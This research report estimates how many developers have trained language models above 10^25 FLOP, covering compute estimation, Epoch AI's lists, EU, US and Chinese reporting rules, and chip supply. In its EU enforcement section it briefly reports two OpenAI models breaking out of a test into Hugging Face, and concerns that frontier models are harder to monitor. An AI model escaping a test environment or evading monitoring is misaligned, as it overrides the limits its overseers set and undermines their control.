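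Utilisation is the fraction of their peak speed that chips achieve in practice. OpenAI said that it trained ImageGPT, an early image model, for about 2,500 V100-days, meaning the work of 2,500 of NVIDIA's V100 chips for one day. A V100 can do up to 1.25 × 10^14 operations a second, and a day has 86,400 seconds. Epoch AI assumed 30% utilisation and estimated a total of 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. It gives 30–50% as the usual range for large runs, and at 50% the estimate would be 1.35 × 10^22. Utilisation can also fall outside that range. Thomson's developers measured it at each stage of training, and it was as high as 85% in one stage. Their total was about 2.2 times higher than a flat 30% would have given.

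The amount of computing used to train a model can be estimated from the training cost instead of from the chips used. For Mistral Large, Epoch AI took the known cost and a cloud provider's rental price and worked out how much computing that money would buy.

### Working back from benchmark scores

When a developer discloses none of this, Epoch AI uses benchmark scores as a rough indication of compute, since models that use more compute generally score higher.

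Epoch AI first collects the scores of models with known compute. For each benchmark it then fits an S-shaped curve that relates score to compute. One common form is:

*s* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* log₁₀*C* + *b*))

Here *s* is the score as a fraction, *C* is the training compute, and *a* and *b* are the numbers that make the curve fit best. To estimate an unknown model's compute, Epoch AI reads the curve backwards:

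log₁₀*C* = (ln(*s* / (1 − *s*)) − *b*) / *a*

It repeats this for every benchmark with a score for that model and takes the median.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that *a* is 1.5 and *b* is −36, so that a model with 10^24 FLOP scores 50%. A score of 80% then implies about 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP, and 85% implies about 1.4 × 10^25. That difference of five percentage points puts a model over the threshold, and running the test differently can easily change a score by that much.

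Training methods also improve, so a newer model can reach the same score with less compute. To limit this problem, Epoch AI fitted its curves only to models at least as efficient as the Llama-3 family. It didn't use the method for reasoning models such as o1, whose scores also depend on how much compute they use while answering.

Epoch AI tested the method by hiding the known compute of some models, estimating it from their scores, and comparing the estimates with the true values. It published seven comparisons. The least accurate estimate was for DeepSeek-V2, at 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP against a true value of 1.0 × 10^24. On average the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2, with a 90% range from 1.1 to 5.0.

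Two of the seven estimates put a model on the wrong side of 10^25 FLOP, and both were too high. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP to train, but its scores implied 1.5 × 10^25. A Llama-3 model that took 6.3 × 10^24 was estimated at 2.0 × 10^25. Seven cases are too few to establish a bias, but they give some reason to suspect that a list based on scores will include models below the threshold.

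The method probably works less well for models trained with a lot of compute. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) relates scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, to compute and developer. Among major developers' models with above-median compute, scores rose less than half as steeply with compute as among those below the median. When scores rise this slowly, a small error in a score leads to a large error in the compute estimated from it. The study also found that some developers' models scored well above what their compute and date would predict, so an estimate from scores would overstate how much compute those developers used.

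*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that the model's base version performs about as well as V4-Pro's, with 8 or 16 billion active weights against 49 billion. An outsider estimating training compute from scores alone would give the two models about the same figure. If DeepSeek trained them on equal numbers of tokens, the newer model took a third as much compute or less.

### Why such figures can't show strength

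Epoch AI estimated seven of the figures on its list mainly from test scores: the figures for Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GLM-4-Plus, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. It estimates that training GPT-4o took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Citing that number as evidence that GPT-4o is a strong model is circular, because Epoch AI derived it mainly from how well GPT-4o does on tests.

The circularity is harder to see in statistical work. Compute estimates derived from the curve lie close to it, so adding them to a chart of scores against compute makes the relationship look tighter than it is. They also hide differences between companies. If a company gets unusually good results from little compute, the method overestimates its compute and hides that advantage.

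The same problem can arise with a test that wasn't used in the original estimate, because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)* combines Epoch AI's compute figures with METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI models can complete. It reports that ten times the training compute goes with tasks about five times as long. To the extent that the compute figures were estimated from benchmark scores, this result compares one set of test results with another.

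Epoch AI's documentation advises leaving score-based estimates out of any study of compute and benchmarks. The database has a field that records how Epoch made each estimate, so the score-based ones are easy to filter out. Using them to decide whether a model probably belongs above 10^25 FLOP is imprecise but not circular.

### Recounting the list

Epoch AI labels each of its 33 estimates high-precision, low-precision or speculative. Counting the rows by developer gives this result.

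| Developer | Models listed | High-precision estimates |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 8 | 0 |
| Google | 6 | 0 |
| Anthropic | 5 | 0 |
| Meta | 2 | 2 |
| xAI | 2 | 2 |
| Inflection | 2 | 1 |
| Zhipu | 2 | 1 |
| Mistral | 2 | 0 |
| ByteDance | 1 | 1 |
| Huawei | 1 | 1 |
| NVIDIA | 1 | 1 |
| Aramco | 1 | 0 |
| **Total** | **33** | **9** |

Three of the 33 models, OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo 2 and Veo 3, generate video. Without them there are 30, still from 12 developers.

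Keeping only the high-precision estimates leaves nine models from seven developers and excludes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It is generally accepted that those three companies had trained models on this scale, but they publish less about their training than Meta or Huawei do. The stricter count therefore reflects disclosure more than size. It is useful as a minimum, because even someone who distrusts every indirect method should accept about seven developers.

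"About" is necessary because some of the high-precision figures are very close to the threshold. Inflection reported exactly 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP for Inflection-2. Epoch AI says in its main database that even estimates in its most reliable category, "Confident", may be off by a factor of three. With that much uncertainty, the true figure for Huawei's Pangu Ultra, estimated at 1.1 × 10^25, could be anywhere from 3.7 × 10^24 to 3.3 × 10^25.

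Epoch AI found 22 more models that it believes fell below 10^25 FLOP but could not confidently rule out. If all of them were above that threshold, the total would be 55, but the true number is probably much nearer 33.

DeepSeek and Alibaba have no model among the 33, despite how well their models perform. Published details suggest that the main reason is efficiency. The figures below for Qwen3 and Kimi K2 use weight and token counts from the online *synthetic pretraining tracker*.

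| Model | Developer | Active weights | Training tokens | Pretraining compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 (2025) | Moonshot | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | DeepSeek | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Qwen3-235B (2025) | Alibaba | 22 billion | 36 trillion | 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | DeepSeek | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP |

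V4-Pro, which came out after the list ended, falls just below the threshold. Later training equal to about 3% of the pretraining would take it over. The simple rule also leaves out some of the computation used to relate distant parts of a long text, and DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on passages of up to a million tokens. DeepSeek may therefore already belong on a current version of the list.

### Bringing the count up to date

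The 33 models include none of the current leaders, and the figure of "12 developers above 10^25 FLOP" should be dated mid-2025 wherever it is cited. xAI has since trained Grok 4 using about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the largest training run that Epoch AI knows of.

The best starting point for a current count is the full database in Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025). Epoch AI updates it daily, and readers can download it as a spreadsheet file. DataHub's *All AI Models*, a copy of the data, describes the columns. A reader would keep the rows whose domain includes language and whose training compute is at least 10^25 FLOP, remove those that list a base model, and count the different organisations. The columns for confidence and estimation method show how far to trust each row.

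That filter drops every model without a compute estimate. On the mid-2025 list it would have excluded GPT-4.1, o1, o3, Gemini 2.0 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and it may exclude many of the newest closed models, so someone has to check the rows without an estimate by hand. Very recent models may also be missing from the list. Epoch AI tries to add the most prominent ones within days, but others can take months.

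A much looser definition, with no minimum training compute, gives a larger number. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) studied models available through OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many companies' models. Its sample runs to November 4, 2026 and has 33 developers, of which 17 are American, 13 are Chinese and 3 are from elsewhere. This count leaves out organisations that have a model but don't sell it on OpenRouter, such as Aramco.

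### Errors to check for

**Variants counted as new models.** In August 2026 DeepSeek released a version of V4-Pro named after its date, 0813, two weeks after a similar update to the smaller V4-Flash. A list of names would now contain two V4-Pros and two V4-Flashes. Telling an update from a new training run may take some work. Willison (2026), in *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 (on OpenRouter)*, reports 1.7 trillion weights for the August model, compared with 1.6 trillion in DeepSeek's report on the original. When a model has several versions, Epoch AI's database generally keeps the one that took the most compute, but it also includes others that are notable in their own right.

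Epoch AI's list may include a model that Meta announced but never finished. Meta was still training Llama 4 Behemoth when Epoch AI added it with a high-precision label, which described the compute estimate and not the state of the model. In June 2026 Epoch AI's website had pages for two smaller Llama 4 models but none for Behemoth. This is only weak evidence that Meta dropped it, because Metabrain has no page either. Without Behemoth, Meta would stay on the list because Llama 3.1-405B also qualifies, but it would drop off if the threshold were 5 × 10^25 FLOP.

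**Companies that changed their names.** Epoch AI now lists xAI as SpaceXAI. The maker of the GLM models is called Zhipu on the mid-2025 list and Z.ai in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Somebody who combined old and new sources without matching the names would count 14 developers instead of 12, or 15 if they also counted DeepMind as a separate company. Account names cause the same error on a smaller scale. The OpenRouter study had to merge "meta-llama" with "meta".

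English-language searches can miss Chinese developers. When Rahman and colleagues translated phrases such as "trillion parameter" into Chinese and read the first 100 results on Baidu, China's main search engine, they found many large models they had never heard of. They ran similar searches in 14 other languages, and the Chinese ones were among the most productive. The mid-2025 search relied on Chinese leaderboards instead, so it could miss companies whose models weren't listed on them. Three of its 12 developers are Chinese, compared with 13 of the 33 in the OpenRouter sample. Some of that difference is real, since several leading Chinese models took less than 10^25 FLOP to train. Finding out whether missed companies explain the rest would require repeating the Baidu searches for models released since 2024.

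## What developers must report to governments

The European Union, China and some American states require developers to report on their language models, and a few of these rules cover models that the public cannot use. Many of the reports are confidential, so a regulator may know of a model that appears on no public list. How much a rule helps with a count depends on who must report, what triggers the duty, whether it covers models used only inside the company, and whether the public can see the reports.

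### The European Union's duty to notify

The EU's AI Act regulates "general-purpose AI models". According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally qualifies if training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Wherever it is based, the "provider" has the duties. This is the organisation that develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the European market under its own name.

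Stricter duties begin at 10^25 FLOP of training compute. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than this is as capable as the most advanced ones and therefore poses "systemic risk", meaning possible large-scale harm to public health, safety or society. All training counts towards the total, including the later training that might take DeepSeek-V4-Pro past 10^25 FLOP.

The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. If a company commits to a training run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP for a model it intends to sell in Europe, it knows from the start that the model will cross the threshold. The Commission should therefore hear about the model months before any customer can use it.

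The set of models with systemic risk won't exactly match the set above 10^25 FLOP. A provider can argue that its model is less capable or less risky than the compute suggests, and if the Commission agrees, the model loses the classification. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, but it may not do so often. *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, February 2026) reported from an internal document that the Commission had given the criteria for designation a lower priority.

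The threshold is under review, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. However, in April 2026, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* found no commitment to update it and predicted that tens of models would pass it in the following months. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 above 10^26, each with 90% confidence.

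### What "placing on the market" leaves out

A model reaches the European market when it first becomes available there, whether through an interface, a download, a cloud service or another product. The Commission's guidelines also include a model that never leaves the company if the company relies on it for a process essential to a product or service for others, or if its use affects the rights of people in the EU. A bank that trained a general-purpose model and used it to decide Europeans' loan applications would probably be a provider, even if its customers never used the model directly.

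It is harder to tell whether a company must report a model that helps its own researchers. If the company plans to sell the model in Europe later, it must notify the Commission once it knows the model will cross the threshold. If it plans to keep the model for its own research, it could argue that the model isn't essential to anything it sells. The guidelines can't decide the question, because they are not legally binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law authoritatively.

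Aramco's Metabrain is large enough for the stricter duties. But if Aramco's staff use it only for work in Saudi Arabia, it is probably not on the European market, and the Commission would not receive a notification about it. The Act also exempts models developed solely for scientific research, and AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

### The missing list and the public substitutes

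Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. As of early December 2026, there is no sign that it has published one. The list is not on the Commission's pages on Article 52, providers' duties or its voluntary code. The European Commission's announcement that enforcement had started, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), does not mention a list either. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that in September the Commission would not say which versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were available in the EU.

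A list published today could also have large gaps, because the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* gives providers until August 2, 2027 to make models that were on the market before August 2025 comply. This deadline applies to most of the 33 models on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list.

The official list that does exist names the companies that have signed the EU's code of practice, a voluntary way to show that they comply with the Act. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 full signatories. xAI also signed, but only the chapter on safety and security. These names make a poor list of developers because they do not closely match the 12 that Epoch AI found to have models above 10^25 FLOP. Of those 12, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI signed in full and xAI in part, while Meta, NVIDIA, Inflection, Aramco, ByteDance,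 Huawei and Zhipu are not on the list. The signatories also include Black Forest Labs, which is known for image models.

A more promising source is the summary of training content that every provider of a general-purpose model must publish, including providers that release their models' weights. Somebody compiling a list of developers could search for these summaries company by company. The search would find smaller developers that no list of frontier models includes, but it would miss those whose models are not on the European market. Compliance may also be uneven. An official told Bertuzzi (2026) in March that larger providers had been hesitant to share information, including through these summaries.

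### What the Commission can find out

Providers have had to notify the Commission since August 2025, but it could not enforce the duty until August 2, 2026. It can now evaluate models before release and fine a provider up to 3% of its global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For a small company with a turnover of €100 million, the limit would be €15 million, because 3% of its turnover would be only €3 million.

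*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows the European Commission, when evaluating a model, to demand the source code, the weights and any level of access that the provider's own employees have. The Commission can make the provider switch off logging so that the company cannot watch what the evaluators do. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings. An evaluator with this access could directly check a company's stated number of weights.

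The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions. By November, the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had and which incidents had affected the EU (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

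The Commission may not have received all the information that these powers entitle it to request. In July, shortly before the enforcement powers began, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a test and into Hugging Face. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post (Gao, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*).

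### The United States

For almost 15 months, the United States had a federal rule that applied directly to unreleased models. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, required companies to tell the government if they were training, or planned to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, regardless of release or revenue. They also had to report who held the weights, how they protected them and the results of safety tests.

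The order also required reports on computing clusters, including their location, if they could in theory perform 10^20 operations a second. At 40% utilisation, such a cluster would need about 29 days to perform 10^26 operations. The government could therefore have learned of a secretive start-up from its hardware before the company finished a model, although the public would not have seen the report. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025.

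Three bills in Congress would create a federal AI regulator without overriding stronger state laws. None had become law as of early December 2026.

The main American rule in force is the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which has applied since January 2026. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Anyone who has trained such a model, or started to, is a "frontier developer". A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

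The public sees two kinds of document. Large frontier developers must publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks, including risks from models they use only internally. Any frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model. The report must cover the release date, intended uses, languages and a few other facts, but not the number of weights or the training compute. "Deploy" means making the model available to a third party, but sharing it mainly for development or evaluation doesn't count. A company could therefore use a model internally for a year, and let a group like METR test it, without having to publish a transparency report.

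California requires large frontier developers to send its Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. They must do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company sets. The law exempts these summaries from public-records requests and limits access to officials who need to know. It doesn't require a list of internal models, so a summary might confirm that a company uses such models without revealing how many it has.

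Safe Superintelligence would probably not have to submit such summaries. It has no product, so its revenue is presumably far below $500 million. If it trained a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and kept it private, it would be a frontier developer but not a large one. It would have to report only critical safety incidents to the state, such as losing control of the model in a way that caused an injury. Anthropic's revenue is well above that threshold, but the duty to submit summaries would not cover an internal model trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. Most of Anthropic's 2026 releases fall below that level.

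New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, and it will take effect on January 1, 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Its framework and transparency report requirements are identical to California's, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

New York, unlike California, requires an official list of developers. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* bars a large frontier developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state, even partly, unless it files a disclosure statement. The statement gives the company's names, offices and main owners, which for a privately held company means everyone who owns at least 5%. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day. The state must publish a list of the developers that have filed.

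Developing a model is enough to trigger the duty, so a company could appear on the list before releasing anything. The list will name developers but not their models, so it won't distinguish a company with one frontier model from a company with five. It will also omit smaller developers and any that do no relevant work in New York. Illinois may need checking too, since its governor signed an AI safety act in July, according to Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026).

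### China's register of services

China already publishes an official register, with far more entries than any list of developers. By October 31, 2026, the regulator had accepted filings for 1,245 generative AI services, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Local offices had separately registered 955 applications that use a filed model through an interface or similar means.

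China's filing duty applies to services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people, as Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) explains. The duty has no compute threshold, and a company that develops a model but offers no service to the public in mainland China does not have to file.

The total of 1,245 is a count of services, and one company can offer several. A filing can also extend an existing service to more devices without adding a developer. In November, Apple completed a filing that extended "Apple Intelligence" to tablets and laptops, according to a headline carried with Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026). A filing isn't evidence that the company pretrained a model, so some of the services may be built on another company's open-weight model.

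The register's growth probably reflects new products much more than new developers. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives 748 filed services at the end of 2025, so the total rose by 497, or about two-thirds, in ten months. In January the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (2026) reported that the city had over 200 registered "large models", 30% of the national total. Thirty per cent of 748 is 224, so these "large models" appear to be the same filings under another name. By comparison, the OpenRouter sample had 13 Chinese developers.

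The register is still a good place to start a search. A researcher could group its entries by company, remove those that only use someone else's model, and look for technical reports from the rest. China also requires live applications to display the name of the filed model they use and its filing or registration number. Such a rule would resolve many cases like Salesforce's EinsteinGPT.

### Should the reports be public?

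Companies have good reasons to keep some of this information private. The date and size of a company's next training run would help competitors judge its position, much as OpenAI's published loss figures do. A detailed report on an unreleased model could also help somebody steal it. Companies may be more candid about a model's failures if only a regulator will read the report.

The EU and California accept much of this argument. Providers notify the Commission through a confidential system, and California lets developers remove trade secrets and sensitive security details from the documents they publish. Those developers must explain the nature of each removal where they safely can, and keep the original information for five years.

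The argument for secrecy is strong for weights, security measures and training methods, but weaker for the fact that a company has a model above a threshold. New York will soon publish developers' names, and a name reveals very little about how a company trains its models. OpenAI and Anthropic have also chosen to publish results from unreleased models, so they evidently don't regard the existence of every such model as a secret. Delaying disclosure could address much of the remaining objection, since the size of a training run is less useful to competitors once the resulting model is on sale.

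When California's legislature passed SB 53, it found that transparency could improve accountability, competition and public trust, and that some developers' voluntary reports were not consistent or sufficient. Outsiders also cannot catch a company's mistakes if its reports are confidential. In an open letter that Uuk describes, civil society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament point out that the EU's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about compute and test results. The Commission could verify these claims without publishing anything, but the public would then have to trust the Commission instead of the company.

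The table below shows what each rule would reveal about four kinds of organisation whose models the public cannot use. It leaves out incident reports and assumes that each model is above the rule's compute threshold, if the rule has one. This assumption does not always hold, since Metabrain is above the EU's threshold but well below California's.

| Rule and audience | Leading company with an unreleased model | Start-up with no product | Firm that trains for its own use | Armed forces or intelligence agency |
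|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: Commission | Yes, if the company intends to sell it in the EU | Only once it plans an EU release | Only if the use counts as placing it on the EU market | No |
| EU: public | No list so far | No | No list so far | No |
| California: state government | Yes, through confidential risk summaries | No, if revenue is $500 million or less | Yes, if revenue is above $500 million | No |
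| California: public | The company's framework, but not the model | No | The company's framework, but not the model | No |
| New York, from January 2027: state government | The company and its main owners | Probably not, if it is too small | The company and its main owners, if it works on the model in New York | No |
| New York, from January 2027: public | The company's name | Probably not | The company's name, on the same condition | No |
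| China: regulator | No, only services offered to the public | No | No | No |
| China: public | No, only services offered to the public | No | No | No |

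## Estimating how many developers the list misses

Neither the public lists nor the official registers cover every developer, so a total has to include an estimate of the rest. One method is to find out how long developers usually keep a finished model private, then work out how many such models exist at a given time. Another is to estimate how many large models the world's AI chips could have trained, which sets an upper limit.

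### How other developers caught up with GPT-3

In May 2020 OpenAI published a paper on GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights. Two years later Ben Cottier traced how other organisations came to have similar models, in Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*. For some models he worked out both when training finished and when the public heard about them, and both dates are needed to correct for the delay between the two.

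He called a model "GPT-3-like" if it was trained to predict text, used at least 10^23 FLOP of training compute and was dense, meaning that it uses every weight to process every token. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, so the usual estimate of 6 × parameters × tokens gives 6 × (1.75 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^11), or about 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP. A model could therefore qualify with about a third of GPT-3's compute.

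To find such models, Cottier filtered an existing database by compute, asked researchers about others they knew of and went through a list of Chinese models. He then studied nine models in detail. Seven, including GPT-3, met the definition. The other two, PanGu-α and GPT-NeoX-20B, seemed to come from attempts that fell short. The project took about 500 hours and drew on interviews or emails with around 30 experts. Many of its numbers are still best guesses, and some could be wrong by a factor of ten.

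DeepMind, then Google's sister company, finished training Gopher, a better model than GPT-3, in December 2020, within seven months of OpenAI's paper. Meta released the first model that was roughly as good as GPT-3 and had weights available to outside researchers, OPT-175B, in May 2022, 23 months after the paper. It scored about 2% worse than GPT-3 on average across 14 benchmarks, the largest gap at which Cottier counted a model as equally good. Researchers had to apply for the weights, and Cottier thought hundreds to thousands of them could get approval.

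Cottier blamed the slow spread mainly on the cost of compute, and secondarily on a shortage of people who knew how to train large models. He estimates that GPT-3's final training run cost $12 million, or $49 million including experiments and failed attempts. The equivalent figures for OPT-175B were $1.7 million and $6 million, thanks to better chips and methods that other developers had shared. Data was a minor expense, at about $660,000 for GPT-3's raw text. DeepMind and Google already had the chips and the staff, and he thinks they lacked only the knowledge that such a large model would be so useful, which they got from GPT-3.

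Cottier was 85% confident that every publicly known GPT-3-like model came from a company that worked on machine learning and had more than $10 million, or from a partnership with one. This suggests looking for missing developers among such companies and their partners, although he could only study models that eventually became public.

### Correcting for delay

The study gives or implies both dates for three models.

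| Model | Developer | Finished training | Published | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | October 2019 (best guess) | May 2020 | 7 months |
| Gopher | DeepMind | December 2020 | December 2021 | 12 months |
| OPT-175B | Meta | January 2022 | May 2022 | 4 months |

Cottier estimates that testing a model and writing a paper takes about three months. He treats the rest of the gap before publication, four months for GPT-3 and nine for Gopher, as delay. He thinks both companies waited partly because they did not want a powerful model to become widely available too soon. The whole gap is the right figure to use when counting developers, whatever the reason for it.

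A list of organisations with GPT-3-like models, compiled from public information on 1 June 2021, would have missed DeepMind. At least three such models existed by then: GPT-3, Gopher and HyperCLOVA, which the South Korean company Naver had announced a week earlier. DeepMind had finished Gopher, which was better than GPT-3, almost six months before that date, but did not publish it until about six months after.

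Most models lack a reliable completion date, so a general correction has to use averages:

finished but unpublished models ≈ models published per month × average gap in months

If developers publish one model a month and each model waits four months before publication, then four are waiting at any moment. Apart from GPT-3 and OPT-175B, Cottier identified nine GPT-3-like models that became public over roughly the year from May 2021, or 0.75 a month. The average gap in the table is 7.7 months, so about six models would have been waiting at a typical moment that year. Using OPT-175B's gap of four months instead lowers the estimate to three. Gopher is the only model that we can confirm was waiting on 1 June 2021 from the dates above, and three gaps are too few for a reliable average.

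A list can miss a model without missing its developer. The nine models came from seven developers or partnerships, none of which included OpenAI, so in 2021 a hidden model usually meant a hidden developer too. Today most new models come from companies already on every list. To correct a count of developers, the formula should therefore use the number of *new* developers per month as its rate.

Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP can be used to estimate how often new developers appear. Twelve developers joined the list over about 27 months, from GPT-4's release in March 2023 to mid-2025, or 0.44 a month. If developers publish their first model of that size four months after finishing it, 1.8 developers would have one finished but unpublished. If they take twelve months, 5.3 would. The corrected total for mid-2025 would then be 14 to 17 developers instead of 12.

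This correction covers only developers that eventually publish. A model that its owner never reveals has no publication date, so it affects neither the rate nor the average gap. A firm that trains a model for its own use and tells nobody would be missing from both the 12 and the 17.

### Whether developers wait longer now

Cottier expected, with 70% confidence, that the leading developers would become more secretive. He thought they would want to protect their technical lead and intellectual property, avoid regulators' attention, and prevent misuse and the resulting bad publicity. He was right about what they publish. All nine of his case studies came with details of the model's design and training, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now mostly keep such details to themselves.

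It is less clear that they wait longer before releasing a model. A company that sells access loses money while a finished model sits unused, and the best public model now rarely stays ahead for more than about three months. A start-up looking for customers has even more reason to hurry. Safety concerns are a reason to wait, and so is the value of a strong model to the company's researchers.

The charts that Anthropic published in December 2026 include three internal models, from August, September and November. 凤凰网 reports that the company had released none of them by December 5, so the oldest had gone unreleased for at least three months. An average delay calculated only from released models would be too low, because it would leave out models like these, whose delays have not ended. The error would be largest if OpenAI and Anthropic decided to keep some models in-house permanently, as their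 staff have discussed.

Four to twelve months is still a reasonable range for the delay when a developer intends to publish. Correcting for delay doesn't work for a company like Safe Superintelligence, which plans to release nothing until it reaches its final goal.

### What 10^26 FLOP requires

A hidden developer still needs chips, so the number of chips in the world limits how many hidden developers there can be. By the usual rule, a model with 400 billion active weights would reach 10^26 FLOP after training on about 42 trillion tokens.

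NVIDIA's H100, the usual yardstick for AI chips, can in theory perform 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers. On the more precise 16-bit numbers that developers have traditionally used for training, it manages about half that. At 40% utilisation, it does about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. The requirement is then:

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 2.9 million chip-days

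A cluster of 30,000 H100s would need about 96 days. If training worked equally well with 8-bit numbers, it would need about 48.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that in 2024 Anthropic paid about $1.95 an hour for the equivalent of an H100. At that price, 2.9 million chip-days would cost about $135 million. That is too much for a typical company's side project, but a start-up that has raised a billion dollars could easily afford it.

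### Who uses the world's AI chips

Five companies or divisions of companies use a large share of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates for the end of 2025 in H100-equivalents, a unit in which a chip twice as fast as an H100 counts as two.

| User | Best estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
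| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The figure for OpenAI is the best supported, because the company disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of power at the end of 2025. An H100 and its share of the surrounding equipment draw about 1,450 watts, so 1.9 gigawatts could run about 1.3 million H100s. OpenAI also uses newer chips that do more work per watt, which raises the estimate to the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s. As a check, Epoch AI made a second estimate from OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing and got 1.6 million.

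The estimate for Anthropic depends partly on a memo in which OpenAI, a competitor, told its investors how much power Anthropic had. Google and Meta own many chips, but both also use them for advertising and recommendations, and Google uses some to serve cloud customers. Epoch AI had to guess how many were left for their AI laboratories.

The five estimates add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), manufacturers had sold about 20 million by the end of 2025, but some had not yet been installed. If installation takes three months, about 16 million were running, and everyone else had about 9.9 million, or 62% of those running. If it takes six months, about 12 million were running, and everyone else had 5.9 million, or just under half.

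Running all year, 9.9 million chips provide about 3.6 billion chip-days, enough for at most 1,250 training runs of 10^26 FLOP. With 5.9 million chips, the limit is about 740 runs. Nobody thinks there are hundreds of secret developers at this scale, so the limit must be lowered to be useful.

Most of these chips are used for other work. Epoch AI suggests that they run recommendation systems, open-weight models, and software for images, biology and robotics, and that they also serve smaller language-model companies. Even a company that exists to build language models uses little of its compute for final training runs. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and serving customers in 2025, and in 2024 most of its research compute went to experiments. If final runs took a quarter of a developer's compute, the limit of 1,250 would fall to about 310. If, in addition, only a tenth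 of the outside chips belonged to organisations that pretrain language models, it would fall to 31.

That tenth is an assumption, and nobody outside the industry has measured the true share. Amazon and Microsoft show how much could be hidden in it. Epoch AI says it knows little about the size of either company's own frontier work, and thinks both may have a great deal of compute. Either could have a larger model than outsiders realise, though neither would be a secret developer in the usual sense.

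The owner of a big data centre may not be its user, so looking up the owners would not settle how many developers the list misses. In 2026, for example, Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents and could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about ten days.

The limit is also rising. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, twice as many as in the second, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. If the world's stock triples during 2026, as it did in 2025, and the five leading users quadruple theirs, everyone else's share would shrink from 62% to about 49%, but their total would grow from 9.9 million to more than 23 million H100-equivalents.

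### Frontier models that needed less compute

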